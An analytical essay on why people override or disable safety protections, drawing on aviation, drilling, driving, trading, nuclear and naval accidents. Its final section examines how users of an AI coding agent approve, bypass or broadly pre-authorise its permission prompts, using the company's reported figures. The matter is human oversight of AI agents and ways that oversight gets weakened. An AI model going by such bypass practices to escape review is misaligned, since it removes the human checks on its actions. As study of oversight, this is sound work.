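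The NTSB found that Hageland contributed to the Togiak accident by letting pilots use the switch routinely and giving them poor guidance on restoring the alerts. The board therefore gave the bypass more weight in this accident than in the Ketchikan one, even though it had weaker evidence that the alerts were off. The difference is reasonable given that Hageland's managers knew of the practice and allowed it, and that another of its aircraft had crashed three years earlier after spending three-quarters of its recorded hours with the alerts off.

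In July 2018, another floatplane hit a mountain near Ketchikan with its terrain warnings inhibited, about 14 months after the NTSB had asked the FAA to deal with the nuisance alerts. The law required many operators to install the warning system, but Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) reports that the FAA didn't require pilots to use it when flying under visual rules, so they could legally fly with its alerts off.

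None of this shows how much more dangerous it is to fly with the alerts off, because nobody counted the flights that ended safely. But the Saint Mary's recorder showed that pilots had flown one aircraft for more than 9,000 hours with the alerts off, and they would have come to think it was harmless.

### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On the night of 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling for BP.

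The rig's sensors for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas were connected to a computer that could set off sirens and lights to alert everyone on board. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that July that the sensors were working but the sound and light alarms had been disabled (WBUR's *Worker*, 2010). The technical term was again "inhibited". Someone on the rig could still sound the general alarm by hand, but the sensors couldn't trigger it.

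Williams said he had heard that the rig's managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). He had asked about the settings in 2009, and PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reports that the bypass had lasted a year. Williams also said that when he reported the setting, his supervisors told him the orders were to keep it that way, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

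If his testimony is accurate, managers had ordered the bypass, supervisors were enforcing it and the technician responsible for the equipment had objected. That is very different from a pilot pressing a switch alone in a cockpit. The managers made the decision partly for the comfort of the people asleep below, who may not have known about it.

Transocean did not deny that the alarm was inhibited, but said this "was not a safety oversight or done as a matter of convenience" (quoted by World Socialist Web Site, 2010, which found the statement hard to believe). The company argued that a person on the bridge should decide whether a local alarm justified waking everyone on the rig. This design is defensible, because a rig has many sensors and people who are woken every night by trivial faults may stop getting up. But it makes the alarm depend on someone who has to interpret the sensors, decide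 and act while the gas is spreading.

Accounts of what people heard differ. Williams testified that he never heard the general alarm, and Fox News' *Fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reports that workers had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers. Transocean released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. These accounts are compatible if the crew members heard local alarms, or a general alarm sounded by hand. Williams did remember many panel alarms shortly before the explosions.

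The maritime news site gCaptain defended the crew in *Critical Alarms* (2010). It argued that the setting still let the alarms sound a buzzer and only stopped them from taking further action automatically. It also argued that the setting affected only the response to a blowout that had already happened. The second point is true of the blowout but leaves out the explosion that followed. BP's investigation, published in September 2010, put the first gas alarm at about 9:47 p.m. and the first explosion at about 9:49 p.m., so an automatic alarm would have given people roughly two minutes to get away from the gas. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Nobody can say how many of the eleven would have reached safety, and the alarm couldn't have stopped the well from flowing.

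### Two sets of brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Two systems in the car, Uber's and Volvo's, might have braked for Herzberg, but Uber had built a delay into its own and disconnected Volvo's. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives a different reason for each decision.

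Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. The developers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, a delay they called "action suppression", because they worried about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the safety driver to take over, but the car didn't warn the driver until the second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

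The developers had reason to worry, because a test car that brakes hard for nothing can injure the people inside or cause the car behind to hit it. But the delay applied when their software rated braking as most urgent, and it took five-sixths of the 1.2 seconds that remained. Braking hard at the start of those 1.2 seconds would probably not have avoided the collision, although it should have made the impact slower.

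Uber's emergency braking may not count as a safety layer in the sense used here, because it was part of the same software that drove the car. Volvo's factory-installed braking system was clearly separate. It included a collision warning and could brake for pedestrians without the driver's help. Uber disconnected it whenever its own software was driving.

Uber switched off Volvo's system during automated driving because it conflicted with Uber's own, not because of false alarms. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The engineers may have had to choose between the two systems even if they thought Volvo's was excellent. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency and left Volvo's system on during automated driving, so the problem had been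 solvable.

Disconnecting the Volvo system probably mattered more than the delay. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system active and varied how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result is one-sided enough that the conclusion would hold even if the simulations were quite optimistic.

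With both systems restricted, Uber relied on the safety driver. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the phone.

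The driver's inattention is a separate problem from the two decisions about braking. She had switched nothing off, and her behaviour is closer to misuse because she was relying on the automation to drive unsupervised. The developers, by contrast, doubted the automation's judgement enough to delay its most drastic action. Uber's safety case depended on the driver being more sceptical of the automation than the developers were.

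### A trader and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's securities firm in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but a mistake in entering the order created a basket worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024 and published notices describing what happened.

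A window appeared with 711 warning messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader could dismiss the window without scrolling down to the rest, and did so.

The firm also had hard limits, which a trader couldn't override. They automatically blocked $255 billion (57%) of the order. But they applied to parts of the basket, and the firm had no limit that would have rejected the whole basket because of its size. The remaining $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell, went to an algorithm designed to sell shares gradually over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

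The algorithm's slowness limited the damage about as much as any of the protections did. It had sold less than 1% of the shares it received when the trader stopped it. The slow pace was meant to avoid moving the price, but it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The firm's monitoring staff had the same opportunity, but the regulators found that the staff took too long to escalate the alerts they received.

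The firm knew, or should have known, that its window let traders approve 711 warnings after seeing 18 lines. Some people will do that if the window allows it, so the trader was not solely to blame. Forcing traders to scroll would not have guaranteed that they read the messages. One line giving the total as $444 billion would have been much harder to miss.

We can only guess why the trader dismissed the window. Long lists of trivial warnings may have been common on that desk, and dismissing them may have become a habit. Or the trader may have glanced at the visible lines and thought them mistaken, since anyone who believes an order is worth $58 million will find a warning about its size implausible. Then the trader would have been trusting their own typing, and even a very accurate warning system might have looked faulty.

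### Time left and motives

The time available after the danger became detectable ranged from about a second to as long as the operator liked.

| Case | Interval measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | From Uber's software recognising an imminent collision to the impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Tempe | From the software first detecting Herzberg to the impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Ketchikan | Nearly straight and level flight towards the mountain | About 30 seconds |
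| Togiak | From the first caution in the simulation to the impact | 46 seconds |
| Deepwater Horizon | From the first gas alarm to the first explosion | About 2 minutes |
| Citigroup | From the warnings appearing to the order going ahead | As long as the trader chose |

These intervals start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable, but they show where warning a person could have helped. At Tempe, an attentive driver would have needed about the whole 1.2 seconds just to start braking, so a warning would have come too late and only automatic braking could have done much. The Alaskan pilots and some of the workers on the rig would have had time to respond to a warning. The trader had plenty of time, but nothing in the window gave the trader a reason to use it.

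All the operators were under less pressure when they made the protection ineffective than when they needed it. Uber's engineers chose the delay at their desks, and the rig's managers decided to keep the alarm inhibited at least several months before the blowout. Overrides made during an emergency are harder to judge, because the operator is already short of time. Here, decisions made in calm conditions became a problem because they stayed in force after conditions changed. Often they also affected other people. The safety driver had not chosen the braking delay, and the crew asleep on the rig had not inhibited the alarm.

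Of the three motives, distrust is best documented at Tempe. Uber told investigators that it had delayed the braking because of false alarms. The people who knew the software best did not trust its decisions in an emergency. Uber disconnected Volvo's automatic braking system because it was incompatible with Uber's own, not out of distrust.

The evidence that managers on the Deepwater Horizon distrusted the automatic alarm is second-hand. Williams reported what others had told him, and his testimony does not include first-hand accounts from the managers who supposedly gave the order. He said they expected the alarms to be false and also wanted people to sleep. It is unlikely that anyone wanted to sleep through a real alarm, so distrust is a reasonable inference, but weariness of the interruptions is closer to what Williams said.

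In the Alaska cases, the documented motive is weariness with nuisance alerts. Pilots said that frequent nuisance alerts had led them to use the switch, and Hageland allowed it because the alerts could distract crews. The NTSB also suggested that such alerts reduce pilots' confidence in the system, but it based this on earlier research on alarms, not on anything the Promech pilots had said about their own trust. The pilots may well have believed that the system would correctly warn them of a mountain, but they turned it off because it also gave so many unnecessary warnings. The motives of the pilots who died are inferred from those of their colleagues.

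The evidence that distrust was the motive is weakest in the Citigroup case. The trader dismissed the warnings, but the reason could have been distrust, fatigue from seeing too many warnings, or confidence that the order was right.

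## Accident reports: automation surprise, mode confusion and overrides in an emergency

Operators may override automation during an emergency because it surprised them. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied how automation surprises airline pilots.

Woods and Sarter drew on several of their own studies of pilots using cockpit automation, and on other researchers' surveys and incident data. Pilots wanted to know what the automation would do next, why it had just acted as it did, and how it had got into its current mode. They complained that it interrupted them when they were busy, and that they could miss changes unless they watched it constantly. An autopilot can change mode without a new instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew selected minutes earlier. The only sign may be a different abbreviation at the top of a screen.

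Most of these are complaints about feedback. A display that shows the current mode doesn't show what caused it or what will follow. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) argued that the trouble was poor feedback and interaction rather than too much automation.

Most automation surprises briefly delay and irritate a crew. They become dangerous when the crew act on a wrong explanation, because stopping the machine is only a good idea if they know what it is responding to.

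### Three Mile Island

High pressure keeps the cooling water in a pressurised-water reactor liquid, even though the water is far above its normal boiling point. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a tank of water and steam called the pressurizer kept that pressure steady. Operators had learned to judge from the water level in this tank whether the reactor had enough water (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979).

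On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island opened to release excess pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the operators relied on this light and believed the valve was shut. Water and steam escaped for more than two hours.

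An emergency system then automatically and correctly began pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise. They feared that the reactor's coolant system was filling completely, which would have left no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

In fact the reactor was running short of water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the tank towards the open valve. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group TMIA, puts the loss at about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the system's capacity and an average of 320 gallons a minute. The pumps could have supplied three times that much at full flow, but at the reduced flow they replaced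 less than a third of the loss.

The operators could have caught the mistake from the pressure gauge, because an overfull system should have had high pressure and the pressure was falling. But their training had taught them to watch the water level, and their emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until they closed another valve in the same line. The control room also made it hard to notice anything new. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

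Other investigations had blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept their decision as the fundamental cause. An earlier event at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, supports this view. The same kind of valve stuck open there in September 1977. BTW Media recounts that the pressure fell, the level rose, and the operators interrupted the emergency injection before they closed the other valve. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, they had no direct indication that the relief valve was open either. Since crews at both plants made the same mistake, the most likely causes are things they shared, such as their training and instruments.

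The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the emergency pumps because they thought the pumps had responded to a false alarm, but the water shortage was real. None of the three motives for bypassing a protection describes this very well. The operators did not regard the pumps as unreliable or tiresome, and they were not confident that the reactor could do without them in general.

### The John S. McCain

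Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The crew were steering in backup manual mode. Soule's summary of the official findings, *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, reports that the captain thought this mode gave a more direct link between the controls and the steering. Captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too, although the normal mode in the written guidance was a computer-assisted one.

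In the computer-assisted modes, two people in different places had to act to transfer steering control between stations, but in backup manual, a person at any station could take control alone. By choosing backup manual, the crew had given up this safeguard before the emergency.

At 5:19 a.m., the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the speed at the same time, so he ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. During the change, the steering moved to the lee helm as well, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Two crew members told investigators that they had been transferring only the engine controls. According to an NTSB finding reprinted by PassageMaker, the lee helm station likely took the steering on its own.

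The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to keep the ship straight. The transfer of steering control to another station centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported that he had lost steering. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) calls this a "perceived loss of steering", since the steering worked throughout.

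The captain ordered the ship to slow down. Because nobody had linked the two throttles, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept turning the ship for another 68 seconds. The bridge had many displays of propeller speed, and NTSB investigators on a similar destroyer could see such displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. Nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatch for over a minute.

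Sailors in the stern then took over steering. According to the Naval Safety Command, they didn't know that their station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left. Control passed back and forth between the bridge and the stern over 26 seconds. The bridge regained control and turned the rudders to the right less than a minute before the collision, Professional Mariner reports. At about 5:24, the tanker Alnic MC struck the destroyer, killing ten sailors. The tanker's crew had seen the destroyer turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead, according to Singapore's TSIB in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

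The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to press an emergency override button, which would have returned steering control to the bridge and probably prevented the collision. Soule reports that the helmsman thought the button would send steering control to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, told him to go on to the next step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual, the mode the button would select. The ship had been in that mode until 5:20:39, when steering control moved to the lee helm and the mode changed to computer-assisted.

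The crew were therefore wrong about the station and the mode. Their mistake in the emergency was not using an override, which makes this case different from Three Mile Island. The officer's decision not to press the button would have made sense if the mode hadn't changed. She had about three minutes to discover the change.

The Navy mostly blamed the crew's poor knowledge and seamanship. The NTSB also criticised the Navy's procedures and training, with good reason. The ship's qualification programme did not require sailors to show they could transfer control between stations, and the lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different steering system. The 14 people on bridge watch had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. According to ISHN, the NTSB recommended that the Navy tell ships with this equipment to steer in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

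### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia Airbus A320 left Surabaya in Indonesia for Singapore. The system that limits the movement of its rudder had a cracked solder joint and had malfunctioned 23 times that year. The crew received warnings about it at 6:01, 6:09, 6:13 and 6:15 a.m., according to The Jakarta Post (2015).

The prescribed response was to reset two computers in turn with switches on the overhead panel. After the fourth warning, the crew apparently pulled and reset the computers' circuit breakers instead. An account reposted by Radschool says the captain had watched an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier, for the same fault. The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation* points out that he would have had to leave his seat to do it in flight. Officials said the recorder data indicated but did not prove a circuit-breaker reset, according to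 SBS's *Faulty part, crew response 'factors' in AirAsia crash*.

An engineer who resets a breaker on a parked aircraft can wait as long as the computer needs to restart. In the air, neither computer returned to normal. Two more warnings followed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged, and the flight controls changed from Normal Law to Alternate Law. These laws are the rules an Airbus's computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Alternate Law keeps only some of Normal Law's full set of protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The protections the crew lost included the one against a stall, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

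For nine seconds, neither pilot of AirAsia QZ8501 flew the aircraft by hand. It then climbed rapidly. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* describes an apparent miscommunication between the pilots. According to the Indonesian investigators' report, quoted in Aviation Today (2015), the stall warning came on and continued until the recording ended. All 162 people on board died.

An A320 can fly normally in Alternate Law, so the reset alone didn't cause the crash. AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) quotes the investigators, who also pointed to what the crew did afterwards. But the reset was an attempt to fix a problem that had not been endangering the flight, and it left the crew flying by hand without stall protection.

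The crew seem to have wanted to get rid of a message that kept coming back, and probably did not mean to give up any protection. By the fourth time, the message was still correct but had become a nuisance alarm. They may have acted out of weariness, or they may have thought that the engineer's method would fix the fault properly. The investigators asked Airbus to develop a way for pilots to manage repeated warnings.

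### Lufthansa 1829

Less than eight weeks earlier, a Lufthansa crew had switched off the same kind of stall protection on purpose. Their Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, says that two of them froze in place at an angle of around 4.5 degrees about eight minutes after take-off.

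The flight computers compare the three readings and reject one that differs too much from the average. This works well when one sensor fails. Here two sensors had failed in the same way, so the computers eventually rejected the third, the only one still working.

The protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack passes a limit, and the limit falls as the aircraft's speed approaches the speed of sound. By 8:03 a.m., the limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees, about 0.3 below the angle the computers had calculated from the frozen sensors. While the autopilot was on, the protection would not act until the angle was one degree over the limit. But the co-pilot saw something odd on the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, and the protection took effect at once.

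Working sensors would have registered a smaller angle as the nose dropped, and the protection would have stopped lowering the nose. The frozen sensors kept reading 4.5 degrees. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he told the captain that the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. Within 88 seconds of the autopilot being disengaged, the aircraft was flying level again, about 4,000 feet lower.

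In the BFU's chronology of the 2014 A321 incident near Pamplona, the captain stopped the descent with the stick. The crew then flew level for nearly 54 minutes, with the stick constantly more than halfway back, before they disabled the protection. The opening summary of *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, implies instead that normal stick inputs could not stop the descent until the crew had deactivated two air-data computers.

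| Time | What the crew did or learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After 8:05 | Compared the airspeed with the handbook's values for the aircraft's pitch and engine power | The airspeed was right |
| After 8:05 | Looked for a suitable procedure in the handbook | There was none |
| After 8:05 | Reset the two flight augmentation computers in turn | No change |
| 8:24 | Asked technicians on the ground whether they could reset both at once | Yes, but this would bring Alternate Law |
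| 8:36 | Switched off the third air-data computer | No change, so they switched it back on |
| 8:52 | Heard from the technicians that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen | The technicians suggested switching off computers 1 and 2, then perhaps only 2 |
| 8:59 | Switched off the second air-data computer | Alternate Law took over, and they no longer had to pull on the stick |

Each air-data computer processes one sensor's reading. The flight computers had already rejected data from the third air-data computer, so switching off the second left them with only one source. They then changed to Alternate Law without the stall protection. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely in Munich at 9:49.

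A month later, Airbus issued a bulletin with much the same remedy. It told crews to switch off two of the three air-data computers if this happened, and warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent. The captain had been lucky that pulling back worked. A crew for whom it failed would have had a minute or two to find the remedy, which took the Lufthansa crew and their technicians most of an hour.

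Blocked sensors had already triggered the same protection on an Airbus A330, according to the European aviation regulator (EASA, 2012). American regulators later required the flight manuals of the A320 family, which includes the A321, to contain a procedure for blocked sensors. Airlines could remove the procedure once they had replaced a suspect type of sensor plate, according to the US Department of Transportation. Yet two years after the A330 incident, the Lufthansa crew found nothing in their handbook that fitted their situation.

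The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 2008 accident in which a similar fault had the opposite effect. The crew of an A320 that XL Airways was about to return to its owner deliberately slowed the aircraft to test the protection, which didn't work because two sensors had frozen. The aircraft stalled and crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. The crew relied on a protection that had failed without warning, so a rule of always trusting it would not have saved them.

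### What the crews could have known

The Lufthansa crew and the operators at Three Mile Island both thought an automated protection was reacting to a hazard that did not exist. The pilots were right and the operators were wrong, but neither group could tell from how confident they felt. The pilots relied on information about the hazard that did not come from the misleading instrument, and the operators did not.

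| Case | The information that mattered | Who had it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve was open | Nobody directly, but the operators could have inferred it from the falling pressure | More than two hours |
| John S. McCain | The lee helm had the steering, in a computer-assisted mode | Apparently nobody on the bridge realised it | About three minutes |
| AirAsia 8501 | Resetting the breakers in flight could remove protections | Apparently not the crew | 14 minutes between the first and fourth warnings |
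| Lufthansa 1829 | Two sensors had frozen | Technicians on the ground, from data the aircraft sent automatically | About 54 minutes of level flight |

The Lufthansa crew checked the airspeed against the aircraft's pitch and engine power, which didn't depend on the frozen sensors. This gave them good reason to think the aircraft was not about to stall. The operators at Three Mile Island judged the amount of water mainly by its level in one tank. That reading had misled them, and checking it again would only have made them more certain.

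The Lufthansa crew also knew beforehand what they would lose, because they had asked the technicians about resetting both flight augmentation computers in flight and learned that it would put the aircraft into Alternate Law. The AirAsia crew interrupted power to the same two computers on their aircraft and learned the effect only when the autopilot disengaged. The Lufthansa pilots may have asked for advice because they were already in serious trouble. The AirAsia pilots had only a familiar warning and may have seen no reason to ask.

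Time helped the Lufthansa crew, but time alone would not have been enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had over two hours and kept acting on the same mistaken belief. The Lufthansa pilots had technicians who were looking at different data, and they could try one thing at a time because the aircraft was stable. In their first attempt, at 8:36, they switched off the wrong computer, the one connected to the working sensor, but this did no harm and they turned it back on.

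The McCain's crew probably had too little time for that kind of diagnosis. The override button would have helped because they could have pressed it without knowing what had gone wrong. They only needed to know what the button did, which they could have learned in harbour. The AirAsia crew could also have learned before the flight what pulling those breakers would do in the air. Crews can prepare for some overrides even if nobody can predict the emergency in detail.

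This is a reasonable reading of four cases, but it relies on hindsight. Investigators know which instrument was wrong, so they can easily identify the useful evidence. The operators at Three Mile Island had a correct pressure reading and a misleading level reading while at least 52 alarms were lit. Nothing showed them that the pressure reading was the one to trust.

### Overrides that nobody investigates

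Three of these four cases became famous because people died or a reactor melted. Nobody was hurt on the Lufthansa flight, but investigators examined it because the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. If the crew had noticed the frozen sensors before touching the autopilot and had switched off the right computers, the incident would probably have led to a maintenance entry and no public report.

This makes accident reports useless for estimating how often an override is the right decision. Nobody has the real numbers, but suppose operators override a protection 1,000 times and are right 950 times. If investigators report on five of the 50 wrong overrides, and on only one of the 950 right ones because it was dramatic, someone who read all six reports would conclude that operators are usually wrong to interfere, although they were right 95% of the time.

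Wrong overrides are also easy to miss when they cause no damage. Operators at Davis-Besse made nearly the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island later made, but their reactor's core was undamaged, and the event got far less attention until the Three Mile Island accident. A plant where operators often interrupt emergency cooling without consequences may look safer than one where they did it once and destroyed the reactor.

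Investigators' conclusions can add to the distortion. *Perspectives on Human Error* argues that the search for causes tends to stop at a person whose actions were close to the failure. Stopping there is especially tempting when a protection was disabled, because investigators can point to the person who disabled it. When an override prevents an accident, there is no failure to explain, so nobody looks for the operator who deserves credit.

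Some researchers think the uncounted successes are very important. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper on automation, calls the variability of human work "an indispensable asset", without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. That may be true, and the Lufthansa crew, who had no procedure to follow, are a good example. But a collection of successful improvisations would be as biased a sample as a collection of accidents, because it would leave out failed improvisations such as the AirAsia crew's.

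Counting ordinary flights would give a better answer. During the Lufthansa investigation, airlines gave the BFU analyses of routine flight recordings, meant to show how often single sensors had wrongly given a constant reading. The airlines had used different methods, and the BFU did not know enough about those methods to accept the results without reservation. Airlines could search the same recordings for flights on which a crew switched off a protection and landed normally. They would still have to ask each crew what it had known at the time to judge whether the decision was sound or had only turned out well by luck.

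## What people running AI agents do with their safeguards

Companies that sell AI agents log ordinary sessions as well as disasters, so they can count how often people switch off a protection and nothing goes wrong. Airlines would have to compile a similar record from their flight data. The usage figures below come from Anthropic and mainly describe its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic released several of them while announcing a replacement for permission prompts, which gave it a reason to pick figures that make the prompts look bad. Outsiders can't check the figures because the logs are private.

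### An alarm that always sounds

Claude Code's manual mode asks about commands and file changes but not about reading a file, so a prompt does tell the developer that the agent wants to do more than look. Beyond that, its appearance carries no information about danger, because harmless commands and ruinous ones both trigger it. As an alarm, it has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. With both set to 1, the formula for positive predictive value reduces to:

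PPV = p / (p + (1 − p)) = p

The share of prompts that precede a dangerous action equals the share of actions that are dangerous. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance that a command is dangerous is 1 in 10,000 both before and after the prompt appears. The detector in the earlier calculation was more informative, even though nearly all its alarms were false.

A prompt can protect only someone who reads the command in it and understands what the command would do. When the command is harmless, the prompt is better described as a nuisance alarm than a false one, because it correctly signals that the agent is trying to act but is of no use to the developer.

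Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, gives a rough idea of how rare dangerous actions are. Only 0.8% of about a million actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. The agents' users probably intended most of these, since even sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. Reversible actions can do damage too, but the figure suggests that nearly all the prompts a developer reads would be about harmless actions.

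If a developer got 200 prompts a day and took 15 seconds to read each, that would take 50 minutes. The 200 is an assumption, but Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Anthropic also reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That is four hours a day in a five-day week, so reading the prompts would take up about a fifth of the time.

If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, this developer sees one every 50 working days on average, after nearly 42 hours of reading prompts. By Herley's reasoning about security advice, the reading is worthwhile only if the damage from that command would take more than 42 hours to repair, and only if the developer spots the command. Recovering from the loss of a folder of test files takes far less time than that, but recovering from the loss of a company's customer database could take far more. The developer has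 to spend the same 15 seconds on each prompt because any of them could contain a command that deletes either one.

### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it reported 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection. The mix of prompts may also have changed, but if users had mainly silenced prompts for routine, safe commands, the remaining prompts would have been riskier and the rejection rate should have risen.

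Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before starting work, and the same users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Anthropic infers that users look harder at plans, which is probably right, but a plan also gives them much more to object to. A plan can be safe and still take the wrong approach, whereas a typical command is one small step in work the user has already requested.

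The contrast is evidence against the idea that developers are simply careless. They reject commands often when many of them should be rejected, much as the students in the alarm experiments responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. If 3% of commands are objectionable, rejecting 3% could be perfect performance, but only if users reject the right ones. Checking that requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who catches it, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

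Users can also stop the prompts from appearing.

| What Anthropic counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts approved | August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans rejected | August 2026 | 39% |
| Interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed | August 2026 | 25% |
| Users who had bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | August 2026 | 62% |
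| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | June 2026 | 49.5% |

The 25% is a share of sessions, and the share of people could be much smaller. If one user in ten bypassed the checks every time, and each of them ran three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for a quarter of all sessions. The 62% is a share of people, but it groups someone who has once told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) with someone who never sees a prompt. It also includes people who tried the bypass once and then stopped using it.

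According to Anthropic, 5% had standing rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run anything through a programming language such as Python, which has the same effect in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they cover all active users, nearly half had in effect given up approval prompts for commands. If they cover only users with a rule, about a quarter of all users had. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

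Some of these people may not realize they have given up a protection. A rule that allows Python looks narrow, but a Python program can delete files as thoroughly as a shell command can. A developer who wrote such a rule to run a test script may believe that the agent still has to ask before it does anything drastic. This is close to mode confusion, because the developer lacks a protection that seems to be on. Anthropic says that many users set up broad rules for convenience, but that doesn't show whether they understood how broad the rules were.

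By contrast, a narrow rule that lets the agent run a code formatter without asking removes only harmless prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts deserve attention. Counting all rules together would classify a developer who adds this one as having bypassed a safety layer, even though the rule slightly improves a poor alarm.

For a developer who wants fewer interruptions, bypassing all the prompts also takes less work than setting up a safe alternative. The bypass needs no upkeep. Anthropic describes its sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

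### More approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's February study found that people with more experience used full auto-approve more often. Those who had run fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes the rise as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily.

The average would rise gradually even if each developer approved everything by hand for a while and then switched completely, as the threshold model predicts, as long as they switched at different times. Distinguishing gradual individual change from sudden switches would require following the same people from session to session.

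The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study was published on 18 February 2026 and covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who disliked the agent had mostly stopped using it. The rise from 20% to 40% could come partly from who stayed, and the study can't separate the effects of long experience and heavy use. The rise fits the cost-benefit prediction that the heaviest users of a system are the most likely to disable its protections, which the car counts supported only weakly. Anthropic also suggests that, because the product asks for approval by default, some users may need time to set it up as they like.

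Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people replace one kind of supervision with another. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

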